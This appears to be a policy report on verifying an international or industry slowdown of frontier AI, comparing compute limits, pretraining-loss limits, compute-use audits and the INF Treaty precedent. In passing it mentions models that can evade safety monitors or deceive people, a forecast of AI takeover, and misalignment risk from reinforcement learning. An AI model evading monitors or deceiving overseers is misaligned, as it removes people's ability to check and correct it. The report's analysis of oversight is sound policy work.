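An agreement could ban training runs above a certain number of operations, but as methods improve, developers could train more capable models without exceeding the limit. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, about 5,100 chips could produce an equally good model in the same time two years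 later. The limit would have to fall by 60% a year to keep prohibiting models of that quality, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

By Kaplan's account, a compute limit of 10^26 would already miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor may be dangerous already or soon. Another forum user replied that Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. A compute limit could therefore still catch the largest runs, but compliance with it would not show that progress had stopped.

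### Pretraining loss and capability scores

Pachocki's proposal avoids this problem by limiting pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss falls as models improve, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value. The limit would still apply if better methods reached that value with less compute.

Most of Kaplan's December essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is about the weaknesses of this measure. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

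| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130 and 140.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching a subtler one might require reading the training code and data, or training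 the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training of today's base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher without better pretraining.

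They still support a loss limit because it would slow development somewhat and companies could strengthen it later. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. Each company now measures loss on its own data, so the figures aren't comparable between companies.

Kaplan would track three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, since outsiders can't otherwise test unreleased models. The first two measures work better together, because auditors have less reason to trust a low capability score if the model can evade its monitors. Acceleration is the hardest of the three to use as a limit. Even with months of access, METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

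### Internal use

Pausing large training runs would not stop a company from using its existing models to find better methods. An agreement that slows AI research automation also has to cover what companies do with their compute between those runs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to account for how companies use their computing power. A company would log each job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and which AI agent launched it, if any. It would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, monitoring, and research that improves capabilities, and publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

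In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that cut would reduce research speed to about 58% of what it was. If AI progress slowed by the same proportion, *s* would fall from 2 to about 1.17 in the earlier example, and the margin would rise from −6 to 11 months.

A limit on the *share* of compute would not stay effective for long, though. If a company's total compute triples each year, as Kwa estimates, 20% of it would exceed the original 66% after about 13 months. The agreement would need to limit the absolute amount or keep lowering the share.

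Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent compute elsewhere and leave it out of the accounts, or label capabilities research as something else. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% might really use 26%, and the margin in the example would be 6.5 months instead of 11. Auditing would still be worthwhile with that much error.

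They also suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 randomly chosen projects not classed as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If disguised capabilities work used 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. If it used only 1%, the chance would be 26% for one disclosure but 95% over ten, or about five months. Someone would still have to recognise the work as capabilities research, which is difficult because much research improves both safety and capabilities.

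The same logs could help verify a waiting period. Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. An auditor could check the logs to see which model ran each research job. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the new model before it helped build the next one. The company could keep working with its older models, so a 30-day wait would delay development by less than 30 days.

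Some of the necessary access already exists. Anthropic has published figures on its own compute allocation and plans to host evaluators from several organizations, giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But METR had to drop its planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute, so an agreement should guarantee access to the logs instead of letting each company decide whether to grant it.

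### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected each other's bases, watched missiles being destroyed, and stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in each country.

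Formal talks began in November 1981, and inspections started about 79 months later, in July 1988. An AI agreement on the same schedule, with talks starting in December 2026, would have its first inspections in July 2033. This timeline understates the work, because the two governments already had satellites for monitoring each other and years of experience with earlier arms treaties. Anthropic says the infrastructure and trust for such regimes took decades to build.

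Verification took up only part of the 79 months. The Soviet side walked out in late 1983, and the talks stalled for more than a year. Once both leaders wanted a deal, they settled most of the details within about two years. AI talks might therefore go faster if both governments felt threatened by the same risk.

However, the treaty's inspectors had an easier task. A missile is a distinctive object with one purpose, while the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. The treaty also had only two original parties, each in control of its own missiles, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind competing companies as well as governments.

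The treaty also provided no neutral judge to settle disputes, only a commission where the parties could discuss them. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A five-year dispute over a missile is a serious failure, and one over an AI model would be worse because it would outlast several generations of models.

### What governments have agreed and what they have proposed

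Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on September 21, 2026. The 22 original signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents.

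The leaders' most relevant request is that UN members explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. But they did not call for a slowdown, and neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

The United Kingdom wasn't among them either, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own proposal on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

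- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact is a more promising route to a joint slowdown than the September statement. But the guardrails don't include a slowdown, and the fourth is too broad to verify. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the standards may be more specific.

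| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside auditors at six US companies | Agreed voluntarily, due by December 31 |
| US–China hotline for reporting incidents | The White House has taken steps to establish it |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Work has begun, voluntarily |
| International institution with a role in verification | Proposed for UN members to explore |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |
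| Common limits on pretraining loss | Proposed by Pachocki |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | Proposed by Amodei |

The agreed measures would help people see what companies are doing, but none of them commits two companies or two countries to slowing down together.

### The case for pausing

Paul Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can recognise danger in time and protect their models from theft. Reaching that point might take six to twelve months, which seems a small delay given his forecast of about a 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year.

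Christiano's proposal gives the pause a purpose and a condition for ending it. Anthropic's six-week delay has similar aims but is much shorter. Christiano's pause would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because researchers can improve algorithms through many small experiments. Compute accounts could help, since even small experiments use chips.

Amodei argues that a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Unlike today's models, those of 2023 couldn't act on their own or deceive people well, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is a good reply to the objection that companies would waste the time, provided researchers get enough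 compute to study today's models.

### The case against

The most common objection to a slowdown is that less cautious developers would catch up. Anthropic accepts that this could leave everyone less safe, and has also argued that democracies, not authoritarian states, must lead in AI. The think tank CFR argues that the race can't slow down and describes Anthropic's proposal as extremely complex arms control. These are strong arguments against a long pause by US companies alone. They are weaker against a short one that leaves the companies with most of their lead, and against a verified joint pause, in which nobody catches up.

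Work could also continue in secret, and even a slow hidden project would gain on a leading company that had stopped. A project that started six months behind would need five years to catch up at 10% of the leader's normal speed, and one year at 50%. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still keep a one-year pause safe, as long as they found any large project.

Even honest companies could build up unused progress, which Larsen and colleagues call an "overhang". If researchers kept finding better methods during a pause, a company could apply them all at once when it ended, and overseers would face a sudden jump in progress. Someone could also leak or steal the methods in the meantime. Most forms of slowdown have this problem, because a company that moves its compute away from research can move it back. Larsen and colleagues still expect the extra time to help, especially if developers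 lift the limits gradually, and they would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well.

A pause could also delay cures for diseases. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a one-year pause delayed such cures by a year, many people who might have lived would die. But people could still use existing models during a pause on new capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51% during a slowdown, so doctors and scientists could get more use out of current models while they wait for better ones.

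### Could verification be ready in time?

A joint slowdown gains time only if it starts before the dangerous capability arrives. The earlier example leaves 24 months to start one at *s* = 2, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 leaves about 13 months. An inspection regime that took as long to set up as the one for missiles would miss both deadlines by years.

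Verification inside US companies could be ready much sooner. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and they had begun work by November. Companies already track much of what their chips do, so they could start keeping compute accounts within months, although auditors would need longer to make the accounts hard to falsify. A slowdown among US companies would then be possible well within 13 months if the government removed the legal obstacles and every frontier company took part.

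That slowdown could gain at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese companies caught up. The two governments could use this time to build international verification, though they would need to begin before the slowdown started. They seem unlikely to set up a full inspection regime in that time. A narrower agreement on the largest data centres is more plausible, since both sides can find those from satellite images and electricity use. It would leave smaller clusters unchecked, and those become more useful as training methods improve.

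Several preparations make sense even if nobody agrees to a pause. IFP, a US think tank, recommended in August that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the same proposals, describes the aim as enabling agreements between parties that don't trust each other. Brakel also wants countries to invest more in hardware verification, meaning ways to check what chips are doing from the chips themselves.

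Companies and institutes could start without a treaty by agreeing on what counts as capabilities research, keeping logs in a common format, and building a shared test for pretraining loss. They could also hold trial inspections in which one team hides a training run among ordinary jobs and another tries to find it. If inspectors kept missing large runs even with the company's full cooperation, governments would know not to rely on that method to verify an agreement between rivals.
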